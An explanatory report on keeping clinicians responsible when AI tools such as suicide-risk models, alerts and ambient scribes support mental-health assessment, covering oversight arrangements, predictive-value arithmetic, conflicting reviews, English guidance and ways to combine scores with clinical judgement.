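# Keeping a clinician responsible for the decision when AI supports mental-health assessment

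## What the tools do and what it means to keep a human in the loop

In a mental-health assessment, a clinician works out what is wrong with a patient, how much danger the patient faces or poses to others, and what should happen next. Psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses and emergency physicians carry out these assessments, and some now use software that estimates suicide risk, proposes a treatment or drafts the notes. Law and professional rules usually leave the decision to the clinician. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the software's output takes effect.

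### What an assessment decides

An assessment may lead to a diagnosis, a prescription, a referral, a discharge home or a bed on a ward. Much of the work concerns risk, above all the risk of suicide, which clinicians assess repeatedly. At GGzE, a Dutch institution that treats about 17,000 patients a year, staff assess suicide risk when treatment starts, during a crisis, before and after discharge from hospital, and before they give an inpatient more freedom, according to Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*.

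Involuntary admission is the most serious outcome. The comparative review *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* explains that every US state allows an emergency psychiatric hold, typically of 24 to 72 hours. The usual grounds are danger to oneself, danger to others, or grave disability caused by mental illness. If one of those grounds persists, a short-term commitment order may follow, with a court hearing within five to seven days. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has required "clear and convincing evidence" for commitment.

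A clinician who sends home someone in crisis may not get another chance to help them. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* that 77% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the year before, and that some patients harm themselves on the day of an appointment. The opposite mistake is to detain someone who doesn't need it, which takes away their liberty without good reason. Marty, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Characteristics of Psychiatric Emergency Situations and the Decision-Making Process* that even an admission that helps the patient violates their autonomy. A patient who is detained after confiding suicidal thoughts may also tell the next doctor less.

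Clinicians differ in when they recommend involuntary hospitalization. Rates vary across the United States, and seniority does not obviously explain the variation. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization*, gave written cases to 246 psychiatrists and trainees and found no association between years of experience and readiness to admit. This variation is part of the appeal of software that applies the same criteria to everyone.

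### What the tools hand over

*Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), defines clinical decision support as a computerized tool that provides "timely and person-specific information". This definition is broad enough to include a symptom checker on a patient's phone. For questions about a clinician's responsibility, it is more useful to define decision support narrowly, as software that gives a clinician a score, alert, recommendation or draft and leaves the decision to the clinician. Chatbots that the public use without a clinician, which *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026) groups with direct-to-consumer tools, are a separate subject.

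A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability of an outcome, such as a suicide attempt, within a stated period. Most of these models use the patient's electronic health record. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has run such a model since 2019. According to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk*, its developers trained it on 3,250 confirmed suicide-attempt cases and 12,695 patients with no such history, and it uses diagnoses, medication, past visits, demographic data and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. The score appears at the start of a routine visit, before the clinician has asked anything.

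An alert is a message that a score has crossed a threshold, and its presentation strongly affects what clinicians do. Walsh and colleagues tested this in 596 visits to Vanderbilt's neurology clinics in which a model put the patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. About half of these visits triggered a pop-up window; in the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel. Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 42% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the others. Both groups had the same model and threshold, so the difference came from the presentation. Neither group had a documented suicide attempt in the next 30 days, so the study shows a change in what clinicians did but not whether patients were any safer.

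Clinicians can also receive scores as a list. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a model called REACH VET on its patients' records and puts the names of high-risk veterans on a dashboard. Coordinators at each medical centre then work with clinicians to contact those veterans and write safety plans with them, as Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reports.

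Triage software suggests how urgent a case is and where to send it. Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot on a mental-health service's web page, lets new patients refer themselves. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, it infers likely diagnoses and files a report with a risk level in the health record. If a patient indicates suicidal intent, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the mental-health service a crisis alert.

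Tools that recommend treatments are further from clinical use. *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of simulated patient models in psychiatry, cites a model that helps choose among ten antidepressants. The model was built on data from 9,042 patients with major depression, and clinicians do not yet use it.

As of 2026, the main clinical use of AI in psychiatry is paperwork, according to *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (Paulus, Torous and colleagues, 2026). The most common tool, an "ambient scribe", records the conversation and uses a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to turn the recording into a draft note. Paulus and colleagues report that these drafts can contain invented facts, facts attributed to the wrong person, more diagnostic certainty than the interview supports, and repetitive phrasing that obscures what is particular to the patient's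 story. The next clinician reads the note, and clinicians copy old notes into new ones, so an error can spread through the patient's record.

### One patient, from arrival to discharge

Denise, an invented patient, is 43. Her sister brings her to an emergency department at eleven at night after Denise sent a text message that read like a goodbye. Denise took an overdose two years ago and lost her job in the spring. She tells the staff that the message was a mistake and that she wants to go home.

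A triage nurse has to decide how long the patient can safely wait, and software may suggest a category. Meanwhile, the registration desk opens the patient's health record, and a risk model may calculate her score. The text message is not in the record, and the overdose can affect the score only if somebody recorded it in a form the model can use. That can't be assumed, because the Dutch team that Hummel and colleagues studied struggled with missing data and underreporting of suicide incidents in its own records.

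When the emergency physician opens Denise's chart, an alert may appear recommending a suicide risk assessment. She calls the psychiatrist on duty, who has years of notes to get through and may read a language model's summary of them. He then talks to Denise, and afterwards to her sister, who mentions that Denise gave away her dog last week. An AI scribe may be recording both conversations, and its draft note may or may not mention the dog.

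The final decision is the one that changes a patient's care or liberty. The psychiatrist can discharge Denise, offer her a bed or start an emergency hold. No tool in this story makes that choice, but software may already have set her place in the queue, put a number beside her name and selected what he read about her past. He decides to send her home with her sister, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment. If he prescribes an antidepressant, a future version of his software might rank the options. A language model may draft the discharge letter, and her name could appear on an outreach list some weeks later.

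### The words for accuracy

Researchers describe the performance of such tools with five terms, and they are easy to confuse.

The base rate is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome within the stated period. Because it depends on the patients, it may differ between Denise's emergency department and a neurology clinic even if both use the same model.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. A tool with low sensitivity misses many of the patients who go on to attempt suicide.

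Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool does not flag. When it is low, the tool flags many patients who would not attempt suicide.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients in whom the outcome occurs. This is the figure the psychiatrist needs once the tool has flagged Denise. It falls as the outcome gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

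AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. *Blocking the Reflection* calls the antidepressant model's AUC of 0.65 promising, but that score is closer to chance than to perfect.

### Who acts, and when

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical AI by whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human *on* the loop, the software starts an action without prior review, while staff monitor it, check some cases afterwards and take over those that meet set criteria. In an automated arrangement, the software does the task alone and passes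 only the exceptions to people. AMIA's one-page diagram, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, uses the starker label "human-out-of-the-loop" for a machine that decides and acts with no human review. A health system can also deploy software silently, running it on live patients without showing the output to anyone in the clinic. Vanderbilt ran its suicide model this way before the trial in the neurology clinics.

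A psychiatric pilot in Utah is due to use these arrangements in turn. Legion Health, a virtual clinic, plans to let AI renew existing prescriptions for stable patients on non-controlled drugs, such as common antidepressants. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Under the schedule in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, a clinician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through. Clinicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, then audit a random sample every month. A request goes straight to a clinician if there are signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the pilot had not begun as of 2 December 2026, though the company meant to launch it before the end of the year.

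Review before a decision takes effect can prevent a mistake, but review afterwards is good enough only if there is still time to correct it. There may be time when an antidepressant is wrongly renewed, but there may not be when a patient is wrongly discharged. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore judge on-the-loop systems partly by whether staff catch errors while they can still be corrected, and they do not treat more automation as the natural goal. One product can also combine different arrangements. Limbic Access sends its referral report to a clinician, but it directs suicidal patients to emergency services without waiting for a clinician to read anything, and few people would want it to wait.

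Experts disagree about whether a human must always stay in the loop. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman says one always must, while the legal scholar Hank Greely says it depends on the evidence.

### What a signature shows

When a human is in the loop, the record of the decision usually ends with a click or a signature. This shows that someone with the authority to approve the output did so, but not whether they read it, compared it with the patient, or would have noticed a mistake.

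In the pop-up group of the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians clicked to say that they would assess suicide risk in 121 visits. Two reviewers found a documented assessment in the notes for 63 of them. Clinicians may well have discussed suicide risk in some of the other 58 visits without recording it, so the figure does not prove neglect, but a click is poor evidence that an assessment took place. In the side-panel group, where clinicians had to look for the prompt, 11 of 12 such decisions led to a documented assessment, although 12 is a very small number.

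Drafted notes have a similar problem. If a clinician changes almost nothing in a draft, either the draft was accurate or the clinician barely looked, and Poursoltan and colleagues warn that an observer cannot tell which from the edits alone. Agreement with a risk score is just as ambiguous. Disagreement does not prove good oversight either. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human reviewers were human errors.

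*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false entries and the least experienced left them in. Omissions are probably harder to catch, a point that *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation across health care, draws from simulation studies. The reader has to notice that something is missing from a draft that still reads well.

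Approving an AI tool's output is also easier than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless while an AI tool marks it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the specialist must justify the choice in writing, reassure the patient, and carry the liability if the tool was right. A psychiatrist who discharges Denise despite a high score is in much the same position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, adds to the difficulty.

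For these reasons, *Beyond Automation*, an essay on medical responsibility, argues that a process with a human formally in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led". *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Duke Health's summary of a commentary, lists four things a clinician needs before human judgement can protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. In Denise's case, the psychiatrist would have to know that her score came from coded records and did not take the text message into account. He would need enough time to check the draft against what she and her sister told him. His hospital would have to let him discharge or admit her against the score, and he would have to see the output before anyone acted on it.

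## How accurate risk scores and clinicians are

When the psychiatrist sends Denise home despite a high score, he trusts his own estimate of her risk over the model's. In studies, neither kind of estimate predicts suicide attempts well among patients who, like her, arrive at an emergency department already in crisis. Two large reviews from 2025 drew on overlapping evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether the models are still worth using.

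### From health record to score

Developers build a suicide-risk model from the records of a large group of past patients. In each record, they pick a moment, such as a clinic visit, and a period after it, such as 90 days. The model can use anything staff recorded before that moment to predict whether the patient attempted suicide within the period. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* used diagnoses, laboratory results, procedures and medications from the records of more than 3.7 million patients in five American health systems. The model in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* also uses depression questionnaires and any history of self-harm. One clinic that piloted it flagged the 5% of patients with the highest scores.

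An algorithm searches for the combination of predictors that best separates patients who made an attempt from those who did not. The resulting model can be quite simple. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. The most common technique was logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds the weights up. The median number of candidate predictors was 150, and the median number in a finished model was 13.

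A risk score estimates how common an outcome is among patients with similar records. Suppose a model puts Denise's risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days at 2%. If that figure is accurate, about two in every hundred patients with records like hers will make an attempt in that time, but the score cannot show whether Denise will be one of them.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates don't match the observed rates. If every score doubled, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a clinician would read 4% where the true risk was 2%. Because attempts are rare, the developers of 41 of the 167 models adjusted their training data to make the outcome look more common, which inflates the scores. They corrected the scores afterwards for only one of these models. A 2017 model from Walsh's group at Vanderbilt showed what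 Seyedsalehi and colleagues call "extremely poor calibration" in two later tests. In one of those tests, the researchers then recalibrated the model by rescaling its scores to fit local outcomes, and the match improved.

Gaps in the records limit a model too. According to *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, 83% of Americans who die by suicide received health care in the year before, yet half had no mental-health diagnosis, so a model that relies on diagnoses has little information about them. Suicide attempts are also recorded imperfectly. The project in five health systems accepted a billing code as evidence of an attempt if expert reviewers confirmed it more than 70% of the time, which means a good many recorded attempts could have been something else.

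Some published models could never be used in a clinic because their developers chose which data to include by counting back from the date of each patient's suicide attempt. A clinician assessing whether a patient will make an attempt in the future has no such date.

### What a flag means

A clinician who sees an alert wants to know how likely an attempt now is. The answer follows from three quantities: the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Let *p* be the base rate. The tool correctly flags a share of all patients equal to *p* × sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flagged patient will make an attempt:

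odds after a flag = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

The left-hand bracket is the odds of an attempt before anyone looks at the score. The right-hand bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a patient who will make an attempt than one who won't. Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds converts them to a probability, which is the positive predictive value.

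*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats a positive likelihood ratio of 10 as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test. A tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% reaches that minimum. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) gives base rates from a study by Kate Bentley and colleagues of 89,957 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Within 90 days of a risk assessment, 0.12% of outpatients, 0.79% of inpatients and 2.4% of patients assessed in an emergency department attempted suicide.

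For outpatients, the odds before a flag are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012. A flag multiplies the odds by ten, to 0.012, which gives a predictive value of about 1.2%. For emergency patients, the odds before a flag are 0.024 ÷ 0.976, or about 0.0246. A flag raises them to 0.246, which gives a predictive value of 0.246 ÷ 1.246, or about 20%.

| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | Predictive value at a ratio of 10 | Patients flagged per 10,000 | Flagged patients who make an attempt |
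|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 1.2% | 505 | 6 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 7.4% | 536 | 40 |
| Emergency department | 2.4% | 20% | 608 | 120 |

The tool performs equally well in every row, but one flag in five precedes an attempt in Denise's emergency department, compared with about one in eighty in the outpatient clinic. Its sensitivity is 50%, so it misses half of the attempts in every setting.

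Real models often have likelihood ratios below 10. Spittal and colleagues list a ratio of 5.3 for a model by Bentley's group, across all settings and over 180 days. If that ratio held for emergency patients over 90 days, the predictive value would be about 12%. Another model, at an Indian Health Service site in the southwestern United States, had a ratio of only 1.3. A flag there raised the probability of self-harm within 90 days from 1.9% to 2.5%, which would hardly justify an interruption.

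The base rates are also uncertain. Bentley's team counted emergency visits with a diagnostic code for a suicide attempt, so they missed attempts that didn't bring the patient to one of those hospitals. The true predictive values would be higher if there were many such attempts.

### Two reviews, two verdicts

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Specificity was high, at 91–95%, while sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%. The 82% figure overstates the models' sensitivity because it comes from case-control studies, in which researchers choose a group of people who harmed themselves and another group who did not. Cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients and are closer to clinical practice, had pooled sensitivities of 45% and 46%. In those studies, the models classified more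 than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk.

The predictive values ranged from 6% for suicide to 17% for hospital-treated self-harm. Individual papers sometimes report far higher values because the outcome is more common in their samples. A Turkish model based on blood counts had a predictive value of 84% in a sample of 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide. Its likelihood ratio was 6.2. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the same ratio gives a predictive value of about 12%.

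The review considers two uses for such models and rejects both. The first is screening, in which software searches the records and sends flagged patients for a fuller assessment. The models met one of 12 standard criteria for a screening programme (the epidemiology of suicide is adequately understood) and partly met another. The second use is deciding who receives scarce or intensive treatment, such as a hospital bed. The review cites a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over 90 days. A service that treated only this group would miss more than half of the suicides, and most of the people it treated would not have made an attempt.

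Spittal and colleagues calculate that a model's predictive values become useful only with a ratio of at least 50 where 6.5% of patients have the outcome in a year, or at least 20 where 16% do. They doubt that models will reach either ratio in practice. Clinicians usually need a forecast for days or weeks, and base rates are lower over shorter periods. In the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A very high ratio also requires a strict cut-off, which makes the tool miss more people.

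The review proposes that hospitals stop sorting patients by risk. Everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm would instead get an assessment of their needs, treatment for factors that can be changed (drinking, low mood, access to means) and aftercare that trials have shown to work. Spittal and colleagues would rather see AI help to identify those factors than predict deaths.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues are, if anything, harsher about the quality of the research. Only 14 of the 167 models they reviewed (8%) had been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from another place or time than those used to build the model. Developers had published just 17% of the models in a form that others could use. Every development study and 27 of the 29 external validations were at high risk of bias, mostly because researchers had used too few patients, handled missing data badly or never checked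 calibration.

Even so, the review identifies five models that ranked patients well and were adequately calibrated when tested elsewhere. One is OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four, by the American researcher Gregory Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or death within 90 days of a mental-health or general medical visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that "blanket criticisms" of suicide prediction are not evidence-based.

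This endorsement should be discounted somewhat. The only two validations at low risk of bias were of OxMIS, so the support for the other four models is weaker. Simon's models for suicide death also overestimated risk two- to fourfold among patients with the top 0.5% of scores. An alert would pick out these patients first, and a clinician who took the predicted risk literally would be badly misled. Two members of the review team, Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, declare that they helped to develop OxMIS.

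### Why the reviewers disagree

Both reviews include Simon's 2018 model for predicting suicide after mental-health visits. Spittal and colleagues list it with a likelihood ratio of 11 and a predictive value of 0.3%, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among the best in the field. Both descriptions are fair, because a flag from the model multiplies the odds of suicide elevenfold, but 997 of every 1,000 flags are not followed by a suicide within 90 days.

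The teams give these facts different weight because they have different uses in mind. Spittal and colleagues judge a model by what happens when a service treats people above a cut-off differently from people below it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to using a single cut-off. They compare suicide models with the Framingham score, which gives a patient's probability of heart disease within ten years, after which doctor and patient decide what to do. Two people just either side of a cut-off have almost the same risk, and the right cut-off depends on the person and the treatment. A clinician might set a higher cut-off for admitting someone who has plenty of support at home. On this view, a model should be judged by its AUC and calibration, which do not depend on a cut-off.

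Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that a low predictive value can be acceptable if the response to a flag is cheap and harmless. They cite an economic model of American primary care in which safety planning and follow-up phone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy was 1.7%. The worked example for outpatients, at 1.2%, falls between the two thresholds, though the comparison is rough because the settings differ. Spittal and colleagues discuss the same economic study and accept that targeting may be cost-effective in some circumstances, but they object that many people below the cut-off would have benefited and get nothing.

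The teams also differ in what they would use instead of a model. Spittal and colleagues compare prediction with offering good care to everyone. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, which introduced a model called OxSATS, starts from the view that most health systems cannot offer 8 to 12 sessions of psychological treatment to everyone who self-harms. If a health system must ration sessions, the realistic alternative to a score may be a clinician's hunch. This disagreement is partly about budgets, so no accuracy statistic will settle it.

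The phone-call argument does not apply to detention. If a hospital detained every emergency patient flagged by a tool with a ratio of 10, it would hold about four people who were not going to make a recorded attempt for each one who was. A low predictive value matters far more when flagged patients are held on a locked ward than when they get a friendly call. Fazel's group therefore has the stronger argument for outreach, but Spittal's group has the stronger argument for a decision like the one about Denise.

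Neither position is based on evidence that scores save lives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel wrote in 2024 that they knew of no study measuring the effect of any suicide prediction model on decisions and patient outcomes. The later trial in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics could not measure that effect either, because it compared two ways of showing a score and had no group of clinicians who worked without one.

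### How well clinicians predict

An inaccurate model may still be more accurate than the clinician reading its score. In Bentley's study, 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals asked patients structured questions about suicidal thoughts, plans, past behaviour and protective factors between July 2019 and February 2023. They then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers calculated the AUC of that single rating and also gave machine-learning models the 87 items that the clinicians had recorded during the same assessments.

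| Setting | AUC of clinicians' overall rating | AUC of the best model using clinicians' recorded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 0.60 | 0.76 |

All of these figures are for attempts within 90 days. In the emergency department, the clinicians' ratings were only a little better than chance.

The models in the table relied on clinicians to ask the questions and record the answers. They did better than clinicians only at the last step, combining 87 pieces of information into one judgement. Weakness at that step is a narrower failing than poor interviewing, and probably easier to fix. Nonacs reports the researchers' suggestion that the health record could show a model's estimate immediately after the assessment.

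The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to clinicians. They had four labels, while a model can separate patients by fractions of a percentage point. A clinician who rates someone as high risk usually acts on it, and if a hospital stay or a safety plan prevents an attempt, the rating counts as a mistake. The treatment also affects the model's results, but the clinician's rating triggered it. Emergency physicians are also mainly deciding whether a patient is safe tonight, which a 90-day outcome measures only indirectly.

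An earlier study, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (2022), found a similar weakness. It followed patients who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017. Of the 1,818 who took part, 1,102 had one-month results. Clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 within six months. Models using health records did slightly better, at 0.71 and 0.65. Models using only patients' answers to a questionnaire were the best of any single source, at 0.76 and 0.77, and adding records or clinicians' assessments raised these figures only a little. Twenty questions combined with a record-based score predicted attempts almost as well as all the sources together.

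Those results favour asking patients over mining their charts. However, the patients had agreed to take part in research and may have been more candid than someone who fears being detained. Denise, who insists that her message was a mistake, might also deny being at risk on a questionnaire.

The 2022 study also shows how much the method of counting suicide attempts affects the measured rate. Using both hospital records and follow-up surveys, it found that 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within one month, several times the 90-day rate in Bentley's emergency departments. The patients also differed, so the surveys may not explain the whole gap. Among the quarter of patients with the highest scores, 30.7% made an attempt within the month, which by the formula above corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 3. A mediocre tool used in a very high-risk group can have a better predictive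 value than a good tool used in a lower-risk group.

There is little evidence on how accurately clinicians predict suicide deaths, as opposed to attempts. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, cite the largest study to compare clinicians with a structured assessment. Clinicians' AUC for suicide death was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.73), which is compatible with anything from worse than chance to fairly good. Lagerberg and colleagues know of no British study of how accurately unaided clinicians predict suicide after self-harm. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* points out that clinicians also disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, so the doctors Denise might meet vary a good deal in ways an average AUC doesn't show.

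### The official advice in England

English guidance agrees with Spittal and colleagues. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that, under 2022 guidance on self-harm from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), clinicians should not use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who is offered treatment and who is discharged. Assessments should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

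NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025) calls prediction tools, scales and the sorting of patients into low, medium and high risk "flawed", because suicidal impulses "can shift in minutes". It describes static risk categories as "unacceptable". The guidance aims for every patient with suicidal thoughts to have a personal safety plan. Jeya Balakrishna, patient safety lead at the Royal College of Psychiatrists and a contributor to the guidance, welcomed the move away from "tick-box risk assessments" (*New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych*, 2025).

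The guidance cites a finding that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental-health services had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. This is good evidence that a "low" rating should not reassure anyone, but weaker evidence that the ratings are uninformative, because that depends on how many of the patients who survived were also rated low. If 95% of all patients had that rating and 80% of the deaths were among them, patients with higher ratings would still be dying at more than four times the rate of the rest.

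The point about impulses shifting within minutes is a strong objection to using a score to clear someone for discharge. Denise's record will be the same at midnight as at eleven, even if her state of mind changes. The objection applies equally to a clinician's rating that stays in the notes for weeks, but it is weaker against a model that estimates risk over a year to plan follow-up.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues, from Fazel's group, say that NICE based its recommendation on an evidence review with only two studies, and that NHS England then repeated the recommendation. They want both bodies to consider the newer validations. Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change the guidelines, because in their analysis machine-learning models are no more accurate than the paper scales that the guidelines already reject. Members of both teams have a stake in the outcome. Gregory Carter, for example,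 is the last author of Spittal's review and was first author of an Australian and New Zealand guideline that takes the same position as NICE.

American advice is more mixed. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care clinicians to screen patients for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services ask all patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts. Asking every patient this question is different from calculating a risk score from their records, and a service can do either one alone.

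### New tests in 2026

In September 2026 Lagerberg and colleagues, including Fazel, published the first external validation of OxSATS in England. The model uses 11 routine facts, such as age, sex, previous self-harm and the method used, to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after a hospital visit for self-harm. Its developers built it using data from Swedish registers. The English test covered 16,130 people who came to a large general hospital in Oxford between 2000 and 2018, and 106 of them died by suicide within a year.

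The model still ranked patients by risk reasonably well in the Oxford data, with a c-index (a measure closely related to the AUC) of 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden. However, its predicted probabilities were too high. For every 100 suicides it predicted, only 57 occurred, partly because suicide after self-harm was less common in the Oxford data. The data also lacked one predictor, current psychiatric medication, so the researchers had to assume its values. After recalibration, the predicted and observed totals matched exactly, but this was expected because the researchers made and tested the correction on the same patients. The original cut-offs no longer apply to the recalibrated model. A hospital that installed the Swedish version unchanged would have given its clinicians scores nearly twice as high as they should be, which is one reason for each service to check a model on its own patients.

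OxMIS also has a successor. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) split it into one model for bipolar disorder and one for schizophrenia and related conditions. They built both on Swedish data and tested them on more than 80,000 patient records in Finland. The AUC was 0.77 for bipolar disorder and 0.68 for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, where the model also overestimated risk somewhat. In both groups, the strongest predictors include male sex, previous self-harm and a psychiatric admission within the past year, which psychiatrists already know are risk factors. None of these three covers a warning sign such as a patient giving away her dog last week.

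Yu and colleagues propose using the models alongside clinical judgement to target "low-intensity preventive interventions", such as more frequent appointments and better safety planning. The results support this modest role better than they would support using the scores to decide admission or discharge. The new tests strengthen the case that a simple model can rank patients usefully in another country, but predictive values remain low because fewer than 1% of the patients in each of these groups died by suicide within the year.

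A risk estimate also does not identify the intervention most likely to benefit a particular patient, a limitation that *Risk of unnatural death following self-harm in South Africa*, another modelling study from 2026, acknowledges about its own results. Identifying that intervention would take randomised trials large enough to show which patients respond to which treatment. Until then, Denise's psychiatrist can learn from a high score that people with her history die by suicide more often than most, but not whether she would be safer spending the night on a ward than at her sister's.

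## How a score and a clinician's assessment are combined

Denise's psychiatrist has her score and his own assessment, and her hospital can decide in advance what happens if they disagree. It can let him override the model's warning, or it can offer help to every patient whom either the score or the clinician's assessment places at high risk. This choice affects how many patients get help, and how many get it needlessly, even if the model and the psychiatrist don't become more accurate.

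### In series or in parallel

In June 2019, researchers met at the US National Institute of Mental Health to discuss how health services should use suicide-risk models. They later described two basic arrangements. In series, the model scores everyone, and the clinician assesses only the patients it flags and can cancel a flag. In parallel, clinicians also assess patients the model has not flagged. They cannot cancel its flags, and a warning from either the model or the clinician is enough to trigger help.

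Health services have mostly planned for the series arrangement, which is practical because software can score a whole patient population cheaply, while every assessment takes a clinician's time. The arrangement makes sense if the model and the clinician both measure the same risk imperfectly. The clinician's assessment is then a second, more expensive test that removes some of the model's false alarms.

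The parallel arrangement makes more sense if the model and the clinician detect different risks. A model built on years of records might be better at detecting long-term risk, and a clinician at detecting danger in the next few hours. A clinician might notice someone who is likely to make an unplanned attempt, while the model identifies a patient who has been suicidal for months. The model might also do better with patients who have a psychiatric diagnosis, and the clinician with those who have none. The researchers offered these as possibilities to test. If any of them is true, a clinician who cancels the model's flags will sometimes cancel a correct warning about a danger that an interview doesn't reveal.

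Denise's psychiatrist knows about the text message and the dog, which her score cannot reflect. No sensible emergency department would skip his assessment because her score was low, so the only choice in her case is whether to let him override a high score.

A rule against cancelling flags can leave the final decision to the clinician, as long as the flag triggers only an offer, such as a safety plan or a phone call the next day. The psychiatrist would still decide whether to admit or discharge the patient.

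### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 patients have a risk assessment in an emergency department, and 240 of them will attempt suicide within 90 days. This is the 2.4% base rate from Bentley's study. For illustration, suppose the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 93%, and the clinician has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the clinician is equally likely to miss a patient whether or not the model does.

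If the hospital acts only when both give a warning, it finds 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the patients who will make an attempt. It wrongly flags 0.07 × 0.20 = 1.4% of the other patients, so the specificity is 98.6%.

If the hospital acts on either warning, it misses a patient who will make an attempt only when the score and the clinician both miss that patient. This happens in 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of such cases, so the sensitivity is 80%. A patient who will not make an attempt is left unflagged only if both are correct, so the specificity is 0.93 × 0.80 = 74.4%.

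| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged per 10,000 | Flagged patients who make an attempt | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 93% | 827 | 144 | 17% |
| Clinician alone | 50% | 80% | 2,072 | 120 | 6% |
| Both must agree | 30% | 98.6% | 209 | 72 | 35% |
| Either is enough | 80% | 74.4% | 2,691 | 192 | 7% |

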